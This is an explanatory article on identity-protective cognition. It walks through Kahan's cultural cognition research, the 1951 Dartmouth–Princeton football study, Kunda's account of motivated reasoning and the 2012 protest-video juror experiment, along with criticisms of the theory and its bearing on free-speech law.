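# Identity-protective cognition: how group membership changes the way people judge the same evidence

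## What identity-protective cognition is and where the idea came from

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence in ways that keep one's factual beliefs in line with those of a group one values. Researchers use it to explain why people from different groups can read the same study, or watch the same film, and report different facts. In *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006), the legal scholars Dan Kahan and Donald Braman point out that Americans divide by social group over questions such as whether gun control reduces crime, even when they have the same education. Beliefs on unrelated questions also go together. Someone who thinks gun control does nothing to deter violence will probably also think global warming poses little danger, although neither belief is evidence for the other.

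Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, did most to develop the idea. His paper *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* starts from the benefits of belonging to a group, which include material help, status and self-esteem. A belief that most of the group rejects can put these benefits at risk, so members have a motive to share the group's view of the facts whether or not it is correct. Kahan later argued that this motive may be rational. The process is unconscious, unlike what survey researchers call expressive responding, in which someone privately doubts the group's view but repeats it to a pollster anyway.

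Identity-protective cognition is easily confused with motivated reasoning and partisan bias. Motivated reasoning is the broader category of reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, whatever the source of that wish. A smoker who finds reasons to doubt that smoking is harmful is engaging in motivated reasoning, even though no group is involved. Partisan bias means judging otherwise identical information or conduct more favourably when it helps one's own political side. The term covers this pattern whatever its cause, which could be identity protection, different prior beliefs or insincere answers.

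Kahan and colleagues sort people by cultural outlook and study how it shapes their beliefs about facts, a research programme they call cultural cognition. Identity protection is only one of the mechanisms they study; trust is another. Kahan and Braman note that few citizens can check whether the death penalty deters murder, so they rely on people they trust, who tend to share their values. A citizen can therefore adopt the group's belief without being motivated to protect their identity.

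### The Dartmouth–Princeton game

The classic demonstration of identity-protective cognition is half a century older than the term and concerns a football game. On 23 November 1951, Princeton beat Dartmouth in the last game of the season. Princeton had won all its previous games, and its star, Dick Kazmaier, had just appeared on the cover of *Time*. Kazmaier left the field in the second quarter with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player broke his leg in the third. The referees penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25. Princeton's student newspaper accused Dartmouth of deliberately trying to cripple Kazmaier. Dartmouth's student newspaper replied that stars often get hurt, and that Princeton's coach had used the injury to stir up his own players.

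The psychologists Hastorf and Cantril, one at each college, studied the quarrel in *They Saw a Game* (1954). They first gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton undergraduates a week after the game. The game was "rough and dirty" according to 93% of the Princeton students, compared with 42% of the Dartmouth students. Another 39% of the Dartmouth students wrote in their own answer, "rough and fair". Asked who started the rough play, 86% of the Princeton students blamed Dartmouth, while 53% of the Dartmouth students blamed both teams.

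They then showed the same film of the game to members of two Dartmouth fraternities and, about a month later, to members of two Princeton clubs. The viewers marked every breach of the rules they noticed as they watched, and rated each one "mild" or "flagrant". These were the average counts:

| Viewers | Infractions by Dartmouth | Infractions by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| 48 Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
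| 49 Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

Both groups of viewers counted nearly the same number of infractions by Princeton, so they disagreed only about Dartmouth's conduct. Princeton students also rated Dartmouth's infractions flagrant about twice as often as mild, while Dartmouth students split them evenly between the two. Later, a Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest watched the film, could not find the infractions the press had described, and wired the college to ask for the part he thought had been cut out.

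Hastorf and Cantril argued that a football game contains far more happenings than anyone can take in, and that a person experiences those that have some significance given that person's purposes and assumptions. In their words, the game "actually was many different games". They rejected the natural reading, that everyone saw the same game and then interpreted it according to their loyalties.

Their phrase "purposes and assumptions" covers two different explanations. Princeton students may have wanted Dartmouth to be guilty. They had also spent weeks on a campus whose newspaper described Dartmouth's dirty play, and viewers who expect fouls will look for them even if they don't want to find any. The students were not randomly assigned to a college, so the study cannot separate the effect of loyalty from the effect of the different things each campus had heard. It also had no neutral count of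 fouls. Judging by the penalties, the Princeton viewers may have been right to see more fouls on Dartmouth's side, in which case the even-handed Dartmouth tally may be more distorted.

### Kunda and the limits of wishful thinking

Psychologists argued over this same ambiguity in the 1970s. Critics of the motivational view pointed out that every experiment that seemed to show people believing what they wanted to believe had another explanation, because the conclusion they wanted might also have seemed more plausible given what they already thought. Some theorists decided that experiments could not settle the matter. In her influential review *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda said the deadlock arose partly because researchers had asked whether wishes affect conclusions but seldom how.

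Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal that motivate reasoning and can conflict. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods of thinking that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods that seem most likely to produce it.

By 1990 there was already good evidence on how accuracy goals affect reasoning. In a simulated murder trial, the psychologist Philip Tetlock told some participants that they would have to justify their beliefs to others. Those participants were less likely to give too much weight to whatever evidence came first. The warning made no difference when Tetlock gave it after the evidence but before the verdict, which suggests that the goal changed how people took in the evidence, not just how cautiously they reported their views. Wanting to be accurate does not always help,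 however, because people also need to know a better method and be able to use it.

Kunda proposed that people with directional goals search their memories for facts and rules that would support the conclusion they want, and combine these into new beliefs if they have to. A student who hopes to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may come up with a theory of why a certain personality trait leads to good grades. The search feels fair because people do not notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, or that a different goal would have led them to other memories. Kunda called this the "illusion of objectivity", a term borrowed from earlier researchers.

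The account also holds that people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they give up the conclusion they wanted if they cannot. If identity protection is a kind of directional reasoning, it should have the same limit. Groups should then differ more where the evidence leaves room for argument, as a film of a rough game does, and less where the facts are plain.

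### Two scales and four groups

Colleges are ready-made groups, but to study disputes over public policy, Kahan and colleagues needed another way of sorting people, which they took from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Their book *Risk and Culture* (1982) argued that people play down the dangers of activities that their preferred way of life depends on, and readily believe in the dangers of activities they disapprove of. Douglas had classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" concerns whether individuals should fend for themselves or rely on one another, and "grid" concerns how far characteristics such as sex, race, class and lineage should determine a person's place in society.

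Kahan and colleagues turned each dimension into a survey scale. Respondents say how strongly they agree or disagree with a list of statements, and the combined answers give a position on each scale:

- **Individualism versus communitarianism.** "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" counts towards individualism. "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met" counts towards communitarianism.
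- **Hierarchy versus egalitarianism.** "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts towards hierarchy. "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society" counts towards egalitarianism.

Earlier researchers had used a separate scale for each outlook, so one person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. Using one scale per dimension gives each person a single position on it, and combining the two scales gives four groups: hierarchical individualists, hierarchical communitarians, egalitarian individualists and egalitarian communitarians. Kahan illustrates the hierarchical individualist with a cattle rancher who resents outside interference and runs a household and a workforce in which everyone has a set role.

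*Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2005), a draft of the study that later introduced the term "identity-protective cognition", lists the groups' average answers side by side. The data come from a 2004 telephone survey of 1,844 American adults. A higher score means that the group saw more danger. The environmental score combines global warming, nuclear power and pollution. The abortion question concerned the woman's health, not the morality of abortion.

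| Outlook | Environmental risk | Danger from guns | Health risk of abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.80 | 2.26 | 2.73 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 3.06 | 2.59 | 2.93 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 3.23 | 2.69 | 2.40 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 3.35 | 2.94 | 2.47 |

Hierarchical individualists worried least about climate and the environment, and were the most inclined to think that guns make people safer. Egalitarian communitarians took the opposite view on both. On abortion, however, both hierarchical groups saw more danger than either egalitarian group, and hierarchical communitarians saw the most. Kahan and Braman explain the gun result by arguing that guns symbolize the hunter, the protector and the self-reliant father to people with a hierarchical and individualistic outlook, and patriarchy, racism and distrust of strangers to egalitarians and communitarians.

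These are tendencies, and the groups overlap a good deal. On guns, where the split was widest, the gap between the two extreme groups was only slightly larger than the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers typically lie from the average. The two scales still improved predictions based on ordinary political labels. In Kahan and colleagues' analysis, party, ideology and personal characteristics accounted for 27% of the variation in beliefs about guns. Adding the scales raised this to 40%, and whether a respondent was conservative then no longer mattered.

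That comparison makes the scales look somewhat better than they are. Several of the statements are close to political opinions, so it is not very surprising that people who think government regulation is wasteful also doubt the dangers it is meant to reduce. The scales are also American, and Kahan concedes that they would probably work badly if simply translated for use in Sweden or Brazil.

### The white-male effect

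The term "identity-protective cognition" came from efforts to explain a pattern in how people rate risks. Surveys from the 1990s onward had shown that white men rate many kinds of risk, from pollution to handguns, lower than women and members of minorities do. Researchers called this the white-male effect and had no good explanation for it. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) considered several possible explanations. Differences in education could not account for the effect, since the gap remained among people of equal education, and men and women differed even among scientists who assess risks for a living. Women's role as caregivers could not account for it either, because African-American men gave much the same ratings as women.

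Their own explanation was that some white men had more to lose. In a hierarchical way of life, men gain standing from authority in industry and government, so a claim that industry is poisoning the environment is an accusation against them. Women in the same way of life gain standing mainly from running a home, so the accusation affects them less. If this is right, the gap between the sexes should be large among hierarchists and small or absent among egalitarians.

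Figures in the 2005 draft show that pattern. Among hierarchical individualists, white men scored 2.61 on environmental risk and white women 2.90. Among egalitarian communitarians, the scores were 3.23 and 3.35, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Once Kahan and colleagues allowed for the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men, neither sex nor race predicted concern about the environment in the rest of the sample. According to *Key Insight*, a later post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, the men responsible for the pattern, who are both hierarchical and individualistic, make up less than a sixth of the population.

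Abortion was a harder test of the idea because the threat was to a different group. Kahan and colleagues reasoned that easy access to abortion lowers the standing of women who have built their lives around motherhood, and predicted that hierarchical women would see the most danger in it. This was true among white respondents, and hierarchical women accounted for the whole difference between the sexes. However, Black respondents rated abortion as riskier than white respondents did even after the researchers controlled for outlook, which did not fit the idea. The researchers described their explanation for this in the draft as conjectural.

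In 2005 the researchers called the force behind these patterns "cultural status anxiety". By 2007 they had substantially revised the paper, tied it to psychological work on motivated reasoning, and replaced that phrase with "identity-protective cognition". The data still came from a survey, which could show only that people's beliefs correlated with their outlooks. Respondents were given no evidence to weigh, so their answers could equally have reflected whom they trusted or what they had happened to hear. The earlier draft had called for experiments to identify the mechanism. Kahan's group later ran such experiments, including one in which people with different outlooks watched the same film of a protest.

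## Kahan's theory of why people reason this way

The surveys linked people's beliefs about risk to their cultural outlooks, but could not show why outlook should affect what people believe about facts. Kahan argues that most people have more to gain from agreeing with their friends about climate change or gun control than from being right. He calls this expressive rationality, because a belief on such a subject also expresses which side a person is on.

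### What a wrong belief costs

Kahan starts from how little one person's opinion matters. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that burning fossil fuels does not warm the planet. Her fuel use makes no noticeable difference to the climate, her vote will almost certainly not decide an election, and nothing she says on the subject is likely to change policy. So her mistake does not put her or anyone she cares about in greater danger. Kahan cites the economist Anthony Downs, who argued in the 1950s that voters have little reason to inform themselves.

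Disagreeing with her friends could harm her much more. If the people around her treat doubt about climate change as a sign of loyalty, they may decide that someone who accepts it is foolish or untrustworthy. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, list the possible consequences as loss of trust among peers, stigma in the community and even lost economic opportunities. She is therefore better off interpreting evidence in whatever way keeps her in agreement with her group. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (2017), Kahan says that ordinary people "have a bigger personal stake in fitting in" than in understanding the evidence correctly.

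Kahan adds a social penalty for disagreeing with one's group to Downs's argument, to explain why people's errors line up by group. If mistakes simply had no consequences, people would have no reason to study the subject, but their errors would not necessarily follow this pattern.

The theory applies only to facts that have come to signal group membership, and Kahan and colleagues think these are rare. Americans do not divide by group over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. People don't lose friends over such questions, and those with different outlooks generally come to agree with the scientists.

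When a position on a factual question has become a sign of group membership, people benefit individually from reading the evidence the way their group does, but the combined effect harms everyone. If all groups do this, a democracy will take longer to recognise a real danger, or may never recognise it. No one can solve the problem by changing their own mind, because that would damage their standing in the group and leave policy the same. Kahan calls this the "tragedy of the science communications commons", after the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal.

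For this reason, Kahan doubts that giving people more correct information is enough. He expects them to accept false information that suits their group and resist corrections. He thinks it is better to break the link between the fact and the group. For example, he thinks opinion on smoking shifted partly because health campaigns changed what it meant in some communities to dismiss the evidence of harm.

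### The same argument in odds

In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (2016), Kahan states the theory more precisely using Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence should change a probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before the person sees the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, and it measures the weight the evidence deserves. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and one below 1 counts against the claim.

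Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that banning concealed handguns reduces crime, so their prior odds are 1:1. Both read a study whose results are three times as probable if bans reduce crime as if they do not. One judges the study by its methods, assigns it a likelihood ratio of 3 and reaches odds of 3:1, or 75%. The other belongs to a group that opposes the ban. For her the study is incongruent, meaning that it goes against her group's position; a study that supported that position would be congruent. She finds reasons to think the study is worthless, assigns it a likelihood ratio of 1 and stays at 50%.

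The gap grows with more evidence. If both people read four more independent studies of the same strength and treat them as before, the first reaches odds of 243:1, or more than 99%, and the second stays at 50%.

Bayes' theorem alone does not show that the second person made a mistake. It tells people to multiply their odds by the likelihood ratio, but not how to work out the ratio. She might also have had an innocent reason for assigning 1, such as having read the study before and already taken it into account. To call her biased, Kahan has to add a rule that the ratio must come from criteria that lead towards the truth and do not depend on what the reader already believes. He then distinguishes kinds of reasoner by how they arrive at the ratio:

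| Reasoner | What sets the likelihood ratio | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The strength of the evidence | Stronger or weaker evidence |
| Identity-protective | Whether the evidence is congruent | A change in what the evidence means for the group |
| Confirmation bias | Whether the evidence fits the prior belief | A change in the prior belief |

Confirmation bias is the tendency to credit evidence because it fits what one already thinks. Kahan gives the example of someone who is convinced that humans are not changing the climate, reads a report to the contrary from the US National Academy of Sciences, and concludes that the Academy's members know nothing about climate. An identity-protective reasoner might react the same way, but Kahan claims that her tie to her group causes the reaction, not her prior belief. That tie also explains why she doubted climate change in the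 first place.

The two accounts should predict different results on an unfamiliar subject, where people have no prior belief to defend. Kahan cites experiments on nanotechnology, in which people who had read about its risks and benefits were more divided along political lines than people who had not.

Identity-protective cognition and confirmation bias should also predict different results when something changes a group's stake in a claim but not its members' prior beliefs. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, some people read about geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract global warming, before they judged the evidence that warming is happening. People who favoured free markets then rated the evidence much more highly, presumably because accepting it no longer seemed to require more regulation. People who distrusted markets found it less convincing than similar people who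 had read about the need for stricter limits on emissions. Confirmation bias does not predict these shifts. However, the free-market readers may simply have disliked regulation, in which case their reasoning was motivated, but not by concern for their standing in a group.

### What the theory predicts

If the theory is right, people's judgements of the same evidence should flip when only its political meaning changes. Kahan therefore recommends that experimenters show everyone identical material, vary which side it helps, and compare the weight people give it. Final beliefs are a poorer guide to bias, because someone can weigh the evidence fairly and remain a sceptic. For example, a person who thinks the odds of a claim being true are 1:100, and who gives a supporting study its full likelihood ratio of 3, ends at odds of only 3:100.

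The bias should also appear in every group, since people of all political outlooks depend on others who share their values. It should be no stronger among conservatives than among liberals.

Surprisingly, the theory predicts that skill at reasoning makes the problem worse. In *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, Kahan (2013) argues that people with little skill can fit in well enough by following their friends and the public figures they trust. Skilled people can also find faults in an unwelcome study and work out which side of a technical question suits their group. They are quicker to notice when a claim threatens the group, so they more often feel pressure to fit in.

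Two rival theories make different predictions from Kahan's. The first is that the public misjudges risks because it knows little science and relies on quick intuition, which exaggerates vivid dangers such as terrorism and neglects remote ones such as climate change. The second comes from some political psychologists who have revived Theodor Adorno's 1950 work on the "authoritarian personality". They argue that conservatives resist unwelcome evidence more than liberals do because conservatives tend to be more dogmatic, to dislike complexity and to want firm answers.

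| Theory | Who should be most biased | Effect of greater reasoning skill |
|---|---|---|
| Identity protection | Every group, about equally | Wider disagreement |
| Ignorance or careless thinking | People who reason poorly, on any side | Narrower disagreement |
| One side more prone to bias | Conservatives | Narrower disagreement |

This table leaves out the flip in judgements because the flip does not distinguish between the theories. Kahan accepts that careless thinkers might also favour their own side's evidence, and that conservatives might do so if the theory that blames them is right. An experiment that finds only a flip is therefore weak evidence for identity protection in particular. The prediction about skill is a much better test because both rival theories predict the opposite. But Kahan's 2013 experiment clearly supported that prediction in only one of the two conditions where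 he expected it to.

That study also bears on the theory that conservatives are more prone to bias. A national sample of 1,750 American adults took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The tempting answer is 10 cents, and the correct one is 5.) Liberals solved 0.75 puzzles on average and conservatives 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Republicans did slightly better than Democrats. Much of the evidence that conservatives are more biased came from questionnaires in which people described their own thinking, and Kahan thinks people judge their own thinking poorly. But the puzzles don't measure dogmatism, and in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* (2016), he called the question unresolved.

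Ignorance explains some of the disagreement over climate. According to *Due deference to denialism*, a paper on why ordinary people reject established science, climate sceptics typically greatly underestimate how many scientists accept the central claims about human-caused warming. But they are no more likely than other people to be wrong about what climate scientists think carbon dioxide does. A general lack of scientific knowledge would not produce both patterns.

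*Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* raises a more difficult criticism. Research on identity protection has concentrated on a few issues, and there is very little evidence that better reasoners are more hostile to science in general. Kahan can reply that his theory covers only the few facts that have become badges of group membership. This reply works only if researchers can identify a badge before they see whether people divide over it. Otherwise, they could exclude any issue on which skilled reasoners agree by saying it isn't a badge. Kahan has called for research on forecasting which technologies will become divisive, which would help answer the criticism.

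### Whether the costs are as Kahan describes

In his essays on the theory, Kahan asserts the social penalty for holding the wrong belief more than he measures it. He writes that such a belief "could" be "devastating" for a person's standing, but doesn't report how often people who break with their group on climate or guns lose friends or work. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* provides some indirect evidence. It reports that American voters feel increasingly cold towards the other party, and that many say they would be unhappy if a relative married one of its supporters. This shows that people are penalized socially for belonging to the wrong party, but not that a Republican is penalized for accepting climate science while remaining a Republican.

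Kahan himself gives a reason to doubt his theory in the post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, where he says that few people define themselves by ideology and that only very odd people spend a lot of time thinking about politics. If so, most people's friends probably don't keep track of their views on carbon dioxide. He answers that political labels are a rough guide to ties that do matter to people, such as those with neighbours, colleagues and others who share their values.

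Another possible answer is that people only have to fear that their group will punish them. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) presents a formal model in which anticipated sanctions, "real or perceived", count against changing one's mind. When everyone in a group is afraid to disagree, the group looks unanimous, which makes disagreeing seem more dangerous than it is. This fear could sustain the bias even where friends would be tolerant. But it would weaken the claim that the bias serves people's interests, since they would be giving up accuracy to avoid a punishment they did not face.

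The other half of the calculation, that factual mistakes don't hurt the individual, is convincing for climate change but much less so for some of the other subjects Kahan studies. A parent who is wrong about the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, may put a daughter at risk, and someone who is wrong about the dangers of keeping a gun at home may put a whole household at risk. Kahan allows for this in principle. He says people are also parents, professionals and earners, and that identity-protective thinking might work against them in those roles. On that reasoning, groups should disagree less where a mistake would hurt the person who makes it. Yet Kahan found in his own research that cultural groups were divided over both the HPV vaccine and the danger from guns.

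### Whether people can respond without knowing

Kahan's papers describe identity-protective cognition as an unconscious process. The theory depends on this, because a person who knowingly adopted a belief to please her friends would have trouble believing it. The word "incentive", however, suggests that people weigh the consequences of holding a belief, and some readers have understood the theory that way. *Motivated Cognition in Cooperation*, a review of research on self-serving beliefs, describes Kahan's mechanism as "often deliberate" and aimed at avoiding exclusion or reprisals.

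People could reason this way without calculation. They learn what their friends think by spending time with them, which Kahan and colleagues describe as a basic cultural competence that requires no understanding of the evidence. A claim that reflects badly on those friends then feels wrong, and the person looks for its faults. The search can feel fair to the person doing it, as Kunda's "illusion of objectivity" implies.

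Research on self-affirmation gives this some support. Kahan reports that people who have just written about their own good qualities respond more open-mindedly to information that goes against their group's position. The writing changes neither the evidence nor what their friends would think of them, so the result is easier to explain by a feeling of threat, which the boost to self-esteem reduces, than by a hidden calculation of social consequences.

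One objection is that people could get the same social benefits by saying what the group wants to hear while privately believing the evidence. Kahan replies that beliefs reliably dispose people to act in ways that show others whose side they are on. On this view, sincere belief is a more dependable signal than pretending, which people have to keep up. This is plausible for subjects that come up often among friends, and less so for those that rarely do.

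Even if identity-protective cognition benefits people, that doesn't explain how they came to reason this way. Kahan suggests that social pressures favour styles of reasoning that help people fit in, but he asks readers to imagine this process and does not test it.

### Whether "rational" is the right word

Kahan accepts that identity-protective cognition does not lead people towards the truth, but he calls it rational because it serves their interests. He says it reflects "too much" rationality, not too little. The dispute is partly about what "rational" means, since philosophers commonly distinguish between having good evidence for a belief and having something to gain from it. Someone who assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to a study that warrants 3 has made an error by the standard of evidence, even if doing so makes her more popular.

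The word "rational" also suggests that people choose to reason this way, but in Kahan's account they don't. It might be clearer to say that the habit is useful to the person who has it. Even that depends on the consequences for that person, and Kahan says only that reasoning this way is individually rational often, if not always, and on many issues, if not all.

*Due deference to denialism* suggests another way that people who reject science might be rational. They may be relying on people they trust, which is the other mechanism Kahan and Braman described. They may sincerely be trying to find the truth, and could still end up with the same false belief as an identity-protective reasoner.

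Kahan's best evidence against this reading is a study in which participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert when the experimenters had assigned him the position held by the participants' own group. His credentials were the same either way, so participants seemed to base their trust on his position. But someone who already believed that position might, for that reason alone, think less of a scientist who rejected it. *Reasoning about climate change* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2023) raises this objection to the theory as a whole, because partisans on opposite sides also start from different prior beliefs.

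## The protest video experiment

Kahan prefers to test his theory by showing everyone identical material and changing only which side it helps. In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues did this with a film of a demonstration. All the participants watched the same film, but half believed that the crowd opposed abortion and half that it opposed the exclusion of openly gay people from the US military. People with the same cultural outlook gave different accounts of what the crowd did, depending on which cause they thought it supported.

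### The lawsuit and the film

Participants played jurors in a lawsuit that the protesters had brought against the police for breaking up their demonstration. According to Kahan's summary on the Cultural Cognition Project website, the police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into the building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately for their cause. Both sides agreed that the key evidence was a video of the protest, which the jurors then watched.

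The jurors also had to apply a law that, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, forbade intentionally interfering with, obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone trying to enter, leave or lawfully remain on the premises. The protesters' opinions didn't affect whether they had broken this law, so in principle a juror could decide the case without knowing what the protest was about. The jurors answered questions about what had happened, such as whether the protesters blocked pedestrians or screamed in their faces, and gave a verdict.

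The researchers told half the participants that the crowd opposed abortion rights and had gathered at a clinic that performed abortions. The rest heard that it had gathered outside a military recruitment centre on a college campus to object to "don't ask, don't tell", the policy then in force that let gay men and lesbians serve in the military only if they kept their sexuality hidden. The two versions of the video differed only in the editing that indicated what the protest was about.

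The researchers could not find stock footage that suited both stories, because people who protest against abortion tend to look very different from people who protest against military recruiters. Then, in the winter of 2009, members of the Westboro Baptist Church, a small congregation notorious for its anti-gay pickets, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a large crowd of counter-demonstrators met them. The researchers cut their film from 90 minutes of footage of the event and tested it on a group of judges and lawyers, who believed whichever story they heard about the cause and the place.

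This pretest dealt with the worry that viewers might answer differently because one story seemed fake, not because of their politics. The crowd had in fact gathered over gay rights, so the recruitment-centre story was somewhat closer to the truth, but viewers apparently could not tell.

### What the researchers predicted

The researchers sorted participants by the same two scales as in the earlier surveys. FIRE's *Study Shows that Ideology Affects Perception of Whether Speech Is Threatening*, a summary by an American free-speech organisation, gives the main predictions. Because egalitarian individualists reject traditional rankings and imposed norms, they were expected to find the anti-abortion protesters much more disruptive than the opponents of the military policy. Hierarchical communitarians were expected to react the opposite way.

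Kahan and colleagues called each of these reversals an "inversion". They also expected the two groups to disagree with each other whichever story they heard. For the other two groups, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, they predicted only a "bias" within each group and a "semipolarization" between them. These weaker predictions make sense because the values of people in these groups can conflict. A hierarchical individualist, for example, may disapprove of both abortion and governments that tell people how to live.

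### How the four groups answered

The table shows the share of each group who reported that the protesters were blocking pedestrians. The percentages come from a passage of the article that a reader quoted on the discussion site frontpage. The last column shows the difference between the groups.

| Outlook | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% | +35 |
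| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% | −31 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% | −21 |

Most hierarchical communitarians saw blocking at the recruitment centre but not at the clinic, and the reverse was true of most egalitarian individualists. The share who saw blocking was 37 percentage points higher among egalitarian individualists in the clinic condition and 29 points higher among hierarchical communitarians in the recruitment condition.

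Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians were only 6 points apart when they thought the building was a clinic, but 48 points apart when they thought it was a recruitment centre, the widest gap in the experiment. This fits the prediction that they would be polarized only in part.

Answers to the other factual questions, including the one about screaming in pedestrians' faces, followed similar patterns, as did the verdicts. The disagreement about facts is important because jurors could have split over the verdict alone. For example, two jurors might both think that protesters had stood in a doorway but disagree about whether the police overreacted. In this experiment, jurors also disagreed about what the protesters had done.

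Kahan and colleagues slightly overstate their results. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, they write that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim that protesters were blocking the recruitment centre, but 45% of that group accepted it. They also write that the match between the protesters' message and the viewers' values "decisively" shaped the answers. The biggest change was 35 points, among hierarchical communitarians. That is a large effect, but as many as 65% of them could have given the same answer whichever story they heard.

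The table also helps to justify using two scales instead of one, because measuring only hierarchy would have missed much of the disagreement. In a later post for the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan complains that commentators often replace his groups with "liberal versus conservative", and cites the protest study as a case where this loses information. In the clinic condition, for example, the two hierarchical groups differed by 23 points and the two egalitarian groups by 20. If each group counts equally, individualists were about 22 points more likely than communitarians to see blocking at the clinic, whereas egalitarians were only about 16 points more likely than hierarchists.

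### What changing the story makes it possible to separate

In the protest experiment, the researchers decided which story each viewer heard, whereas Hastorf and Cantril could not choose which college their football viewers belonged to. Hierarchical communitarians who thought the protest was at a clinic therefore should not have differed systematically from those who thought it was at a recruitment centre, except in what they believed about the protest. Both groups also saw the same footage, so the crowd's behaviour cannot explain why they reported different facts.

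Between the clinic and the recruitment centre, the percentages rose in two of the four groups and fell in the other two. Simpler explanations would have produced a different pattern. If the film alone had determined the answers, all four groups would have given about the same percentage in both conditions. If the groups had differed only in how strict they were about crowds, each would have given the same answer in both conditions. If people were generally quicker to see obstruction at a clinic, all four percentages would have been higher there.

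With each group counted equally, 58% of viewers saw blocking at the clinic and 59% at the recruitment centre. The story therefore had little effect on how many viewers saw blocking, and mainly affected which viewers saw it.

The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the story. Averaged over the two conditions, about 73% of hierarchical individualists saw blocking, compared with 46% of egalitarian communitarians. Hierarchical individualists may care more about order, or about a person's right to walk through a door. Researchers who used only the recruitment-centre story would have found a gap of 48 points between these two groups and might have attributed all of it to the protesters' message. Using both stories showed that the gap averaged about 27 points, and that the story widened it in one condition and narrowed it in the other.

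### Speech and conduct in American law

The researchers chose a protest because American law treats speech and conduct differently. The First Amendment to the US Constitution gives special protection to speech, so a government faces many obstacles in restricting speech that it does not face in restricting conduct. For example, a city can easily forbid people to block a doorway, but it cannot forbid them to say that abortion is murder.

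It is often hard to say whether an act is speech or conduct. People fix prices and commit treason largely with words, and they express opinions by burning flags. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely thought it a mistake, which he called the "ontological fallacy", to insist that every act is one or the other. He proposed that courts ask instead why the government wants to restrict the act. If it wants to do so because it dislikes an idea, it is restricting speech. If it is pursuing a good unrelated to dislike of the idea, it may punish the act, even when the person meant to send a message.

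Kahan and colleagues show how the Supreme Court has used this approach:

- **Sleeping in a park.** The government may stop people from camping overnight in Lafayette Park, near the White House, to protest about homelessness, because camping damages the park whatever the campers want to say.
- **Burning draft cards.** The government may punish this because it needs the cards as proof that people have complied with the draft.
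- **Burning American flags.** The government may not punish this, because its reason for protecting the flag is to protect what the flag stands for. It cannot rely on the risk of disorder either, if the only cause of the disorder would be that onlookers found the burning offensive.
- **Burning crosses.** The government may punish a burning meant to intimidate, because people have an interest in not fearing attack that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the message.

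Someone then has to decide whether the harm that the law allows the government to prevent has happened. For a demonstration, this means deciding whether the protesters meant to intimidate people or only to persuade them, whether onlookers were afraid of being attacked or just angry, offended or ashamed, and whether the police stepped in to prevent violence or because the public disliked the protesters. The rule is neutral only if the answers do not depend on what the protesters stand for, but in the experiment they did.

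The church whose visit provided the footage was involved in a Supreme Court case on this point. Its members had picketed near a soldier's funeral, and his family had won $5 million in damages. The Court threw out the award because, as Kahan explains it, the family's distress came from the message and so was not a harm the law could compensate. Kahan then imagines a state that responds by making it illegal to "intimidate" mourners. Such a law would be valid, because intimidation is a harm whatever the message. But jurors disgusted by the message would be more likely to decide that the church's members had intimidated someone, so the disgust that the Court had ruled out as a reason for damages would still affect the verdict.

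### Cognitive illiberalism

Kahan and colleagues call this danger cognitive illiberalism, a term that Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) had already used in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, an article about a different video. "Liberal" here refers to the principle that a state should not favour one view of how people ought to live, and should justify its laws by goods that all citizens value, such as safety, health and prosperity. It does not mean left-wing. A passage that Kahan reproduces in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Weekend update* describes cognitive illiberalism as the tendency of people who make political and legal decisions to betray the liberal principle unconsciously, by seeing the facts in a way that suits their own idea of the good life.

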